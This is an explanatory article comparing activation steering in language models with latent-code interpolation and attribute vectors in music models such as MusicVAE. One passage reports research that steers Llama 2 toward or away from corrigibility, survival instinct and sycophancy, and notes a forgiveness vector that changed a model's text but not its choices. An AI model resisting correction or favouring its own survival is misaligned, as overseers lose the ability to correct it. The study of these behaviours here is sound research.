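# Steering AI representations with the interpolation and attribute methods of music models

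## Latent codes in music models and activations in language models

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the vectors it computes as it generates text. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. A researcher finds a direction in activation space associated with some quality of the text, such as a cheerful tone or a tendency to refuse requests, and adds a vector in that direction to the activations while the model runs.

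Generative music models allowed something much like steering some years before language models did. MusicVAE, a system from 2018, turns melodies into vectors and vectors back into melodies. A user can pick a point between the vectors of two tunes to hear a blend of them, or add a direction that makes a tune busier. Language models produce their vectors differently, though, and they lack much of what a musician can rely on in MusicVAE.

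### How MusicVAE encodes a melody

Roberts, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music*, extracted 19.5 million distinct 16-bar melodies, with one note sounding at a time, from about 1.5 million MIDI files (digital scores that list which notes to play and when). They divided every bar into sixteenth notes, so each melody became a sequence of 256 steps, and assigned one of 130 tokens to each step. The tokens are 128 note starts, one for each MIDI pitch, plus "note off" and "rest".

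A melody written out like this takes about 1,800 bits, and most of the possible sequences are noise. MusicVAE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a vector, called the latent code, and then rebuilds the input from it. According to Magenta, the Google team behind the model, the code is meant to leave out the noise and describe only the ways in which real melodies differ.

The encoder is a recurrent neural network, which goes through a sequence step by step and carries a running state along. It passes over the 256 tokens in both directions, and two further layers turn its final states into two lists of 512 numbers, a center μ and a width σ. The latent code z is then a random draw:

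z = μ + σ ⊙ ε

ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In effect, each melody occupies a small cloud in a 512-dimensional space, and each pass through the training data samples a different point from it.

Turning z back into notes is difficult. The obvious decoder is another recurrent network that starts from z and produces 256 tokens in a row, each depending on those before it. Such a network can predict the next note fairly well from the previous notes alone, so training can reduce the error without using z. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had this problem with sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Without special measures, nearly all their training runs ended with a code that carried no information.

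Roberts and colleagues split the decoder into two networks. The first, the "conductor", takes z and produces 16 vectors, one per bar. The second writes each bar's 16 tokens from that bar's vector, with no memory of the previous bar. For bar 9 to repeat a figure from bar 1, the information must therefore come through the conductor, whose only input is z. On 16-bar melodies, an ordinary decoder predicted 88.3% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding notes, but only 62.0% when continuing from its own output. The conductor raised these accuracies to 91.9% and 81.2%.

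### Why the codes fill the space

Minimizing reconstruction error alone does not require an autoencoder to arrange its codes in an orderly way. Bowman and colleagues used such an autoencoder to encode a sentence about buying groceries and another about a favorite animal, then decoded points between them. One result was "horses are to buy any groceries". *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) attributes this to the model placing sentences far apart, with empty regions between them. A region that decodes into something invalid or unpredictable is usually called a hole. Interpolation can still work in a space with holes. Magenta's earlier model NSynth, an autoencoder for the timbre of single notes, blends sounds well enough, although a random point in its space may not decode to a realistic sound.

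A variational autoencoder (VAE) deals with holes through its training objective. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the melody, q(z|x) is the cloud that the encoder assigns to it, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original notes, and p(z) is the prior, a standard normal distribution centered on the origin. The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far the cloud departs from the prior, and for clouds of this shape it has a simple form:

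KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The μᵢ² term pulls every cloud toward the origin. The logarithm increases the penalty as a cloud's width shrinks toward zero, which keeps the encoder from reducing the clouds to isolated points. Reconstruction favors narrow clouds that lie well apart. When these pressures balance, the clouds gather around the origin and overlap. The decoder receives random draws from them, so it has to produce a decent melody from any point inside. This is what Bowman and colleagues mean when they write that the codes "fill the space".

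The objective does not quite guarantee it. It scores one melody's cloud at a time and never checks the ground between clouds directly. Roberts and colleagues also loosened the very term that closes the gaps. With β = 1 the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data; they set β to 0.2, which favors reconstruction. And they let the model have 256 "free bits", an allowance τ below which the KL term costs nothing:

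E[log p(x|z)] − β · max(KL − τ, 0)

That leaves half a bit per dimension without a penalty and penalizes anything above it at a fifth of the normal weight. This was a sensible trade for a tool that has to reproduce users' own melodies, but it means the absence of holes in MusicVAE's latent space needs to be tested.

They say that points near a realistic code in the space should decode to similar music. Every point on a continuous curve between two codes should therefore decode, and the music should change smoothly along the curve. The space should also "disentangle" meaningful qualities, so that a user can change one without changing the others. Magenta adds that any real example should have a code from which the decoder can rebuild it.

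The practical test is interpolation, moving from one code to another through the points in between. For codes z₁ and z₂ the straight-line version is

c(α) = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

with α running from 0 to 1. Roberts and colleagues count it a success if every c(α) decodes to a realistic melody, if the melodies pass from one end to the other in a musically meaningful way, and if a small change in α gives a melody that sounds much the same. In their own experiments they followed an arc instead of the straight line, and MusicVAE did well. It also passed a test of attribute vectors, directions computed to change one quality of the output: adding the one for note density produced busier melodies.

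### The residual stream of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. At one position, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

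The attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Both steps only add to the vector, so at any depth it is the starting vector plus the output of every step so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities of the next token.

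An activation here is the vector at one layer and one position while the model processes a particular input. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it has 2,880 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A prompt of a thousand tokens produces a thousand such vectors after every layer, whereas MusicVAE represents the whole melody with a single vector of 512 entries. In some recent designs, an experimenter would also have to choose a residual stream. The models in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), for example, carry four in parallel.

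One of the two main ways researchers intervene on activations is to replace them. For example, an experimenter can run a model on "The capital of France is", overwrite one activation with the activation from the same place in a run on "The capital of Italy is", and let the remaining layers run. If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, the overwritten activation carried information about the country. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the change in a score, such as how strongly the output favors the correct answer, between the normal run and the altered one. The replacement can also be a vector of zeros or an average activation. Researchers interpolate inside a language model by using a blend of two activations as the replacement.

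The other intervention is to add a vector:

h̃ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, which may be negative or larger than 1. Using α for both the steering strength and the interpolation weight is unfortunate but standard. The two operations are closely related. The interpolation formula rearranges to z₂ + α(z₁ − z₂), so interpolation adds a vector computed from one particular pair. Steering is more ambitious, because the same v has to work on inputs that weren't used to compute it.

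### The linear representation hypothesis

That ambition makes sense only if a quality has the same direction wherever it appears. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, a concept corresponds to a direction φ. Projecting an activation onto φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting φ changes the model's behavior accordingly.

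The idea goes back to word vectors. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", and Roberts and colleagues cite Mikolov's work from that year for attribute arithmetic in music. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as steering, without testing it.

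The strong claim that all features are directions is false. Models place the days of the week on a circle, for instance. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed case isn't one of those features. They want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. Earlier results with word vectors show why the data should be specified. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one.

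The choice of feature matters just as much. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read an attribute from a model's vectors. Probes that labeled pieces as black or white were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes that labeled them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. Whether the board state looks linearly encoded in the same activations therefore depends on how the experimenter describes the board.

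Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a feature is present in the activations from whether the model uses it to produce its output, two questions that papers tend to conflate. A linear probe can show that the feature is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it, which is what matters for steering. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility. A feature has one vector that writes it into the activation and another that reads it out. These can point in different directions, so the best direction for detecting a quality may not be the best one to add.

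The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the final layer, but probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, some of which can hold for a given model while others fail, and this is probably the best approach.

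### What training does for each kind of vector

A MusicVAE code describes a whole piece and is the decoder's only input, so when the code is changed, the decoder has no other source for the old melody. An activation in a language model belongs to one layer and one position. After it is edited, later tokens can still get information from the unedited positions through attention, and the same information may be stored in several places, so a correct edit can still have little effect.

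The larger difference is in how training treats the points between vectors. MusicVAE's training adds noise to every code and keeps the codes close to a known distribution, the prior, so the decoder gets practice on points near each melody's code, and a random draw from the prior is reasonable to decode. A language model is trained to predict the next token in text. During training, its upper layers receive only activations produced by actual text, and no term in the objective concerns a point halfway between two of them. Such a point may still give sensible output, since networks often handle inputs unlike those they were trained on, but that would be an empirical finding about the particular model, whereas it is a design goal of a VAE.

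Vector addition suits language models better than music models in one respect. A language model's layers already add vectors to the residual stream, so a steering vector enters in the same way as any layer's output. But a layer computes its output from the current input, while the experimenter adds the same v every time, at whatever strength seems to work.

### The assumptions of the musical method

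A musician who blends two melodies or increases the note density relies on six assumptions. Roberts and colleagues state some of them, and the rest are implicit in the arithmetic.

1. The attribute has a direction. A single vector makes melodies busier, whichever melody one starts from.

2. Values of the attribute lie in order along that direction, so that a longer step gives more of the quality. Note density has a natural order from sparse to busy. The days of the week do not, and a line is the wrong shape for them.

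3. The path between two codes stays among realistic ones. The KL term gives some reason to expect this in a VAE. In a language model, naturally occurring activations may lie near a curved surface, a manifold, and a straight line between two points on a curved surface generally leaves it.

4. The output changes gradually along the path, with no long stretch where nothing happens followed by a jump.

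5. Every point decodes. A transformer will turn any vector into probabilities for the next token, so failure here takes the form of bad text and not of an error message.

6. Attributes can move separately. This is doubtful for language models on geometric grounds alone: if a model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, as many researchers believe, then the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a step along one is also a small step along others.

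## Computing a direction for an attribute

A musician who wants to make a melody busier by adding a vector first has to find the vector. Researchers in music and in language mostly compute it the same way. They collect examples that have the attribute and examples that lack it, run both groups through the model, average the vectors in each group, and subtract:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

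Here h(x) is a melody's latent code in a VAE, or the activation at a chosen layer and position in a transformer. The result is the difference in means. Computing it requires one pass of each example through the model and no training.

Suppose a latent space has two dimensions, and that the sparse melodies in a collection average (0.2, 1.0) and the busy ones (1.4, 0.6). Then

v = (1.4, 0.6) − (0.2, 1.0) = (1.2, −0.4)

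To make a melody at (0.5, 0.9) somewhat busier, a user might add half of v and decode the result:

(0.5, 0.9) + 0.5 · (1.2, −0.4) = (1.1, 0.7)

Adding all of v would give (1.7, 0.5), which overshoots the busy average because this melody was already a little busier than the sparse average.

Any two melodies differ in key, range and rhythm as well as in density. With large groups, only the differences uncorrelated with density cancel out. If the busy melodies in the collection also tend to be high, v will raise the pitch as well as the density, and the formula does not separate the two effects.

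### Word vectors and smiling faces

The earliest attribute directions came from single examples, as in the "king" and "queen" arithmetic of *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) instead used two groups of face photographs, for instance subtracting the average code of faces without eyeglasses from the average code of faces with them. Adding bangs this way did not change the hair's color or texture. But men and mustaches were correlated in the photographs, and therefore also in the vectors.

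White (2016) found the same problem with smiles in *Sampling Generative Networks*. In a set of celebrity photographs, about 53% of the women were smiling but only 40% of the men, so removing a smile also made a face look more male. White removed this bias by duplicating photographs until the groups were balanced and recomputing the vector. People had also apparently labeled dark photographs as blurry more often, but White could not correct for this by balancing because the set had no brightness label. Instead, White blurred the photographs with a filter and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies, which differ from the originals only in blur.

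The vector also works as a classifier. Its dot product with a code gives a score. In the example above, the sparse average scores −0.16 and the busy average scores 1.44, so a code counts as busy if it scores above the midpoint, 0.64. The melody at (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.24, so it counts as sparse until the move raises its score to 1.04. White's classifiers averaged 86% accuracy on 40 facial attributes, compared with 87% for the best specialized system in the comparison, but the gap was much wider for some attributes, such as "male" (81% against 98%).

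### Five attributes in MusicVAE

Roberts and colleagues avoided the labeling problem by choosing attributes that a program can compute from the notes:

- C diatonic: the fraction of notes that are on the white keys of a piano.
- Note density: the number of note starts divided by the length in sixteenth-note steps.
- Average interval: the mean size of the jump in pitch from one note to the next.
- 16th-note syncopation: the fraction of note starts on an odd-numbered sixteenth with no start on the sixteenth before.
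- 8th-note syncopation: the fraction on an odd-numbered eighth with no start on the previous sixteenth or eighth.

Roberts and colleagues measured all five attributes in 370,000 random training examples. For each attribute, they sorted the examples by its value, divided them into quartiles, and subtracted the mean code of the bottom quartile from the mean code of the top one. Each mean therefore covers about 92,500 examples, and the middle half of the data is not used.

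To test the vectors, Roberts and colleagues decoded 256 random codes drawn from the prior. They then added and subtracted each vector, decoded again, and measured the average percentage change in all five attributes. Each vector consistently changed its own attribute as intended. There were some side effects, such as less 8th-note syncopation at higher density, which they explain largely by overlapping definitions. This is plausible, since a note start counts as syncopated only if there is a gap before it, and a dense melody has few gaps. They also published one melody with the density vector applied at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5.

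The test gives little evidence about attributes that are hard to compute, such as ornamentation or call and response, which the paper left for future work. It also depended on drawing codes from the prior. A language model has no such distribution, so a comparable test has to start from actual prompts.

### Pitch and duration in a music transformer

The most direct way to test whether the recipe needs a VAE is to apply it to a different kind of music model. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Multitrack Music Transformer, which writes orchestral scores one event at a time. An event consists of a type, beat, position, pitch, duration and instrument. The model has no encoder that compresses a piece into a code, and no prior.

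They took 1,280 segments from the top fifth of the corpus by average pitch and 1,280 from the bottom fifth, and recorded the activations at the last event of each. For every layer, they computed a vector as the difference between the two groups' mean activations. During generation, they added each layer's vector, multiplied by α, at that layer. The additions accumulate in the residual stream, so an α of 1 is a bigger intervention here than adding one attribute vector to a MusicVAE code.

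Without steering or a musical prompt, the average pitch was 65.7 on the MIDI scale, where 60 is middle C and each step is a semitone. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 13.35 semitones, a little over an octave, per unit of α. The line accounts for 82% of the variation in pitch (R² = 0.82). The reported p-value, 0.0009, is what a correlation of this size yields with nine data points, so the line seems to have been fitted to the average pitch at nine strengths. The R² therefore probably overstates how predictable the pitch of a single piece is.

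Negative steering also changed pitch more than positive steering did. At α = 2 the average pitch rose by 15.5 semitones, and at α = −2 it fell by 29.0, whereas the fitted line predicts a change of 26.7 in each direction. Duration had a similar fit (R² of 0.86), but positive steering changed it more. The average note lasted 7.5 ticks, the model's unit of time. Negative steering could not shorten it below about 3 ticks, while positive steering lengthened it to 38.

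In a harder test, Prokopiou and colleagues gave the model 16 beats of unusually low or high music and steered the continuation in the opposite direction. For pitch, 93.4% of continuations moved the intended way, by 31.7 semitones on average. Upward steering, which had the weaker effect in unprompted music, succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for downward steering.

Some of the upward success may not be due to steering. The low excerpts averaged between 33 and 48, so a model that returned to its usual 66 without steering would have climbed 18 to 33 semitones. The paper gives no success rate for unsteered continuations. The high excerpts were at most 17 semitones above 66, which makes the downward result more convincing despite its lower success rate.

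Steering may work best at a different layer from the one where an attribute is easiest to read. In the duration results, long and short segments separated most clearly at layer 2, but steering had the most effect at layers 8 to 11.

### From prompt pairs to personas

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, cite word vectors and smile vectors as forerunners of their method, activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiply the difference by a coefficient, and add the result to the model's activations as it processes a new prompt. In one example, the steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (a language model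 from 2019), raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

With only one pair, though, the vector contains every difference between the two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other ends with the other letter. The question's topic and wording cancel within each pair, much as White's photographs canceled against their blurred copies. The letters cancel only on average, and only if the answer that shows the behavior is "A" about as often as "B". The formula above still applies, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

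They took the activations at the answer letter and added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts being corrected or changed, from 0.57 to 0.83. A strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For survival instinct, the average probability was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 at strength 1 and 0.28 at strength −1. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not work as intended on this test, since adding it lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60.

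In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) repeated the method on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same seven behaviors. Raj chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and tested them on another. Across 109 settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by 0.124 on average. Raj also tried random vectors of the same length, vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the original vectors did. All three had average effects near zero. This is the best evidence that the direction itself matters and that the models were not just reacting to a disturbance.

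However, choosing between two letters is a narrow task. Raj also had another model grade open-ended answers from 0 to 4 for each behavior. The sycophancy score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering, and 2.77 with positive steering. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) uses a counterpart to semitones per unit for language models. It plots the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers against α, fits a line, and uses the slope to measure how steerable the model is on that question.

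Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this method to traits that nobody has a dataset for. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model receives a description of a trait and writes forty questions, a grading guide and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. This avoids the limit on MusicVAE's attributes because a trait only has to be described in words, but another model has to judge the outcome.

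Feng and colleagues computed vectors for both ends of the five personality dimensions common in psychology. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100. Four of the ten traits show how much the results vary:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
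| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The unsteered model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect on self-interest to safety training. On a separate personality benchmark, their method scored 9.60, nearly matching the 9.61 from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied how steering affects decisions as well as wording. They computed an altruism vector for the model Qwen 2.5-7B from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. Negative steering had much less effect. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that the model offered more again. Sun and Zhang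 suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations. They also note a simpler possibility, that the model was already selfish, since its unsteered answers were much like those it gave when told to be selfish. The three-tick limit on note duration and the dependable trait fit this second explanation. How far an attribute moves in each direction depends partly on where the unsteered model starts.

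Judging an attribute by text can be misleading. In a trust game, the judge rated the model's text as more forgiving when the forgiveness vector was applied, but the model's actual choices became less forgiving. Note density and pitch do not have this problem, because a program can measure them.

Steering also seems to have more trouble overcoming contrary context in language models than in music models. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode its steering vectors. When Panickssery and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to do the opposite of the behavior being steered toward, steering still raised survival instinct from 0.26 to 0.54, but corrigibility only from 0.53 to 0.59. An instruction is arguably a stricter test than 16 beats of low notes, since chat models are trained to follow instructions and the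 music model was given no instruction to stay low.

### Probe weights and recursive feature machines

A difference in means takes no account of how widely the examples scatter around their averages. A linear classifier does. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example both groups have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. The standard linear classifier for such data divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance:

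w = (1.2 / 1, −0.4 / 0.1) = (1.2, −4)

The second coordinate is the more reliable sign of density, so it dominates w, although the groups lie further apart along the first. This makes w better than the mean difference at telling busy melodies from sparse ones. But adding w to a code mostly changes the second coordinate, which hardly varies among real melodies, so a large step would soon produce a code unlike theirs. The mean difference points from one group toward the other, which is a reason to steer with it even where a probe classifies better.

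Probe weights have worked in practice all the same. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) took its attribute vectors for faces from linear classifiers, and still had to balance the photographs by hand. Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, chose probes because a genre has no natural opposite. They trained them on activations from MusicGen, a transformer that generates audio, using 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic and jazz. During generation they added a probe's weight vector r and rescaled:

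h̃ = (h + αr) / (1 + α)

An audio classifier then rated how well the result matched the target genre. For changes from classical to electronic, the score rose by 0.21 with steering and by 0.13 with a text prompt. For changes from electronic to jazz, it fell with both, though less with steering. The 24 listeners mostly preferred the steered clips as blends of the two genres, but the comparison favored steering because the prompts described only the target genre.

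Recursive feature machines (RFMs) drop the assumption that a linear classifier can read the attribute. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses them on language models, and Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, adapted them to MusicGen. The method first fits a flexible, nonlinear predictor f of the attribute to the activations. Next it computes the gradient gᵢ of f at each example, the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

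M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The method then uses M to stretch the activations along the directions that most affect the prediction, and refits f. Zhao and colleagues ran 15 rounds and steered with the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive.

This method can steer MusicGen toward one of the twelve notes of the scale. The researchers' own classifier detected the target note in 23% of clips at the weakest setting and 82% at the strongest, compared with 8% expected by chance. That classifier was also an RFM trained on the same data, so an independent check of which note had the most energy in the audio matters more. The target note had the most energy in 18.5% of clips at the weakest setting and 66.5% at the strongest, compared with 36% when the prompt named the note.

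Steering barely changed other attributes. RFMs identified the type of scale from MusicGen's activations with 96% accuracy, whereas a linear probe reached 16%, close to the 14% expected by chance. But steering toward a scale type raised the share of clips with the correct type only from 15% to 18%. A nonlinear predictor can detect an attribute even when no single direction represents it, but steering by adding a vector requires such a direction.

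Like Joe and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues compared their method with prompting but not with mean differences, so neither study shows that a mean-difference vector would have done worse. Results in language models are mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many rarely active features, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the mean difference but removes variation unrelated to the attribute. This method outperformed established ones on three language models. The plain difference in means remains a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and better pairs can often fix its typical fault, which is picking up other properties that vary with the attribute.

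### Directions in models trained only to predict

Attributes can have directions without a VAE's KL term, as word vectors had already suggested. Training did not reward an orderly space in the Multitrack Music Transformer or the language models, but subtracting averages still produced vectors that changed the intended attribute. Transformers probably store attributes along directions because their later layers take in the residual stream largely through weighted sums. If a model uses pitch to predict the next note, storing pitch along a direction makes it easy for the later layers to use, and anything added along that direction reaches all of those layers.

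This removes one reason to doubt that the musical method transfers, but only for small steps from a realistic starting point. Steering shifts an activation that real text or music produced. None of these experiments tested midpoints between activations, where the lack of a KL term could matter more.

A working vector also doesn't establish that the attribute lies along a line, since any two groups have a difference in means. For example, adding the difference between the Monday and Thursday means might well turn some Mondays into Thursdays, but adding half of it wouldn't necessarily give Tuesday or Wednesday.

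## Finding out whether the attribute lies on a line

Adding half a vector makes more sense for note density than for days of the week, because density has a natural order. But some of the most basic attributes of music, most clearly key, have no such order.

### The circle of fifths

A key consists of a home note, the tonic, and a seven-note scale that starts on it. C major uses the white keys of a piano. G major, whose tonic is a fifth (seven semitones) above C, shares six of its seven notes with C major and differs only in having F♯ instead of F. C♯ major shares only two notes with C major, although the two are adjacent in what seems a natural order for the twelve major keys, going up the keyboard one semitone at a time.

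| Key | Semitones between its tonic and C, by the shorter way | Notes shared with C major |
|---|---|---|
| G major | 5 | 6 |
| D major | 2 | 5 |
| A major | 3 | 4 |
| C♯ major | 1 | 2 |
| F♯ major | 6 | 2 |
| A minor | 3 | 7 |
| C minor | 0 | 4 |

Which minor key is closest to C major also depends on how closeness is measured. A minor, the relative minor, has the same notes as C major but a different tonic, while C minor, the parallel minor, has the same tonic but three different notes.

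Moving up a fifth at a time passes through all twelve major keys: C, G, D, A, E, B, F♯, C♯, A♭, E♭, B♭, F, and back to C. Musicians draw this sequence as a ring, called the circle of fifths. Chuan, Agres and Herremans (2018) explain in *From Context to Concept* that each key shares all but one of its notes with each of its neighbors, and that keys further around the ring share fewer notes.

A ring defeats the arithmetic of attribute vectors. Suppose a model places the twelve major keys on a circle of radius 1, spaced 30° apart in order of fifths. C is at (1, 0) and G at (0.87, 0.5), so the vector from C to G is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding it to F♯, on the opposite side, gives

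(−1, 0) + (−0.13, 0.5) = (−1.13, 0.5)

The nearest key to that point is B, at (−0.87, 0.5), which is a fifth below F♯. The vector that raises C by a fifth lowers F♯ by a fifth. So no direction orders the keys from low to high, and no single vector has the same effect from every starting point.

### Rings in learned vectors

Music theory doesn't determine how a trained model arranges the keys. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober, 2026) tested skip-gram, a very simple model that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Here the words were the 12 major and 12 minor chords, and the text was chord sequences from Beethoven's piano sonatas and from Beatles songs. In the Beethoven vectors, both sets of chords fell into a ring almost exactly in order of fifths. In the Beatles vectors, the major chords followed that order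 exactly, but the minor chords were less regular.

When the researchers transposed every sequence into all twelve keys before training, the order of fifths became exact in both collections. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because transposing everything makes the keys interchangeable in the training data, which by itself favors a symmetric arrangement such as a ring. It doesn't determine the order, though, since the chords could have been arranged by semitones instead. Shuffling the Beethoven chords across the whole collection largely destroyed their grouping by key, while shuffling them only within each sequence preserved the order of fifths. The ring therefore seems to come from which chords appear in the same passage, and hardly at all from their order within it.

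Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also averaged the vectors of each key's main chords, then moved chords from one key toward another by adding the difference between the two keys' averages. At a strength of 2, the nearest chord after the move belonged to the target key in 63% of the Beethoven cases with transposed training data and in 38% without it.

Some earlier evidence for a ring is less convincing. Chuan and colleagues trained skip-gram on beat-long slices of 23,178 pieces and measured the angle between the step from C major to G major and the step from F major to C major. It was 121°, and the angles for other neighboring pairs of keys were between 109° and 121°. They took this consistency as a sign of the circle of fifths. But both steps include the C major chord, and three unrelated vectors of equal length, all at right angles, would give 120° for that reason alone. A flat ring of twelve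 keys would give 30°. They found better evidence by transposing Bach preludes into every key and averaging the vectors of each version. Versions in neighboring keys lay closest together.

Autoencoders can also produce the ring. In *The Circle of Fifths as Latent Geometry in Bach’s Well-Tempered Clavier*, Sadek and Bakarji (2026) trained one only to reconstruct Bach's collection of pieces in all 24 keys. Its representations of the keys still formed a circle of fifths, with relative major and minor keys more than three times closer together than other pairs.

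A VAE's more orderly latent space does not guarantee this result. In *Exploring Latent Spaces of Tonal Music using Variational Autoencoders*, Carvalho and Bernardes (2023) trained the same kind of VAE on Bach's chorales with six ways of encoding notes as numbers. They encoded each chorale in twelve keys and compared the order of the keys in latent space with the circle of fifths, using a score whose absolute value runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The encoding based on the Fourier transform of the pitches averaged 0.44, while the other five averaged 0.11 to 0.15. One of those five, the text notation ABC, gave the most accurate reconstructions, at 83%. Carvalho and Bernardes looked only at the two directions in which the codes varied most, so they would have missed a ring in other dimensions.

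Keys can also be related in a cycle without lying on a curve. *From Isolated feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) studies MuQ and MusicFM, two models that turn recordings into vectors for tasks such as chord recognition. Lin and Xia trained three sparse autoencoders on copies of the same songs, each copy a semitone higher than the last, and made all three activate the same numbered features at once. If feature 40 in one autoencoder responds to C major chords, feature 40 in the next should respond to C♯ major chords. They then looked for the feature in the first autoencoder that most resembled feature 40 in the second, and called it the successor of feature 40. Following successors sometimes led through twelve features and back to the start.

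Both models had such rings for major chords and for minor chords. Only MuQ had one for key, and it behaved unexpectedly. In B♭ major, the key's feature responded only during chords on E♭, the fourth note of the scale. In minor keys, it tended to follow the relative major. These rings show which features correspond under transposition, but little about distances. They go up by semitones because the method searches for semitone steps.

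Linear probes on the same activations could also detect when a song was on its tonic chord, although the sparse autoencoder had no feature for this. Lin and Xia suspect that such a probe computes the key from chord information. As evidence, they applied a few hand-written rules to MuQ's chord features and identified the key of 64.1% of the songs in one collection, compared with 64.9% for a specialized key detector. A probe can therefore detect the key in a model that has no separate direction for it.

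### Steering the key and the mode of Bach chorales

None of these studies changed the key of generated music. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, tried to with Aria, a transformer that continues a score note by note. They gave it Bach chorales, each cut off just before the end of a phrase, on the dominant, the chord on the fifth note of the scale. In C major this is a G major chord, and listeners expect the tonic chord, C major, to follow. Without steering, Aria produced the tonic chord in 81% of cases.

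The researchers first trained linear probes on Aria's activations. A probe for mode (major or minor) reached 82.1% accuracy around layers 8 and 9, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for key reached 65.5% at layer 15, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 keys the chorales use.

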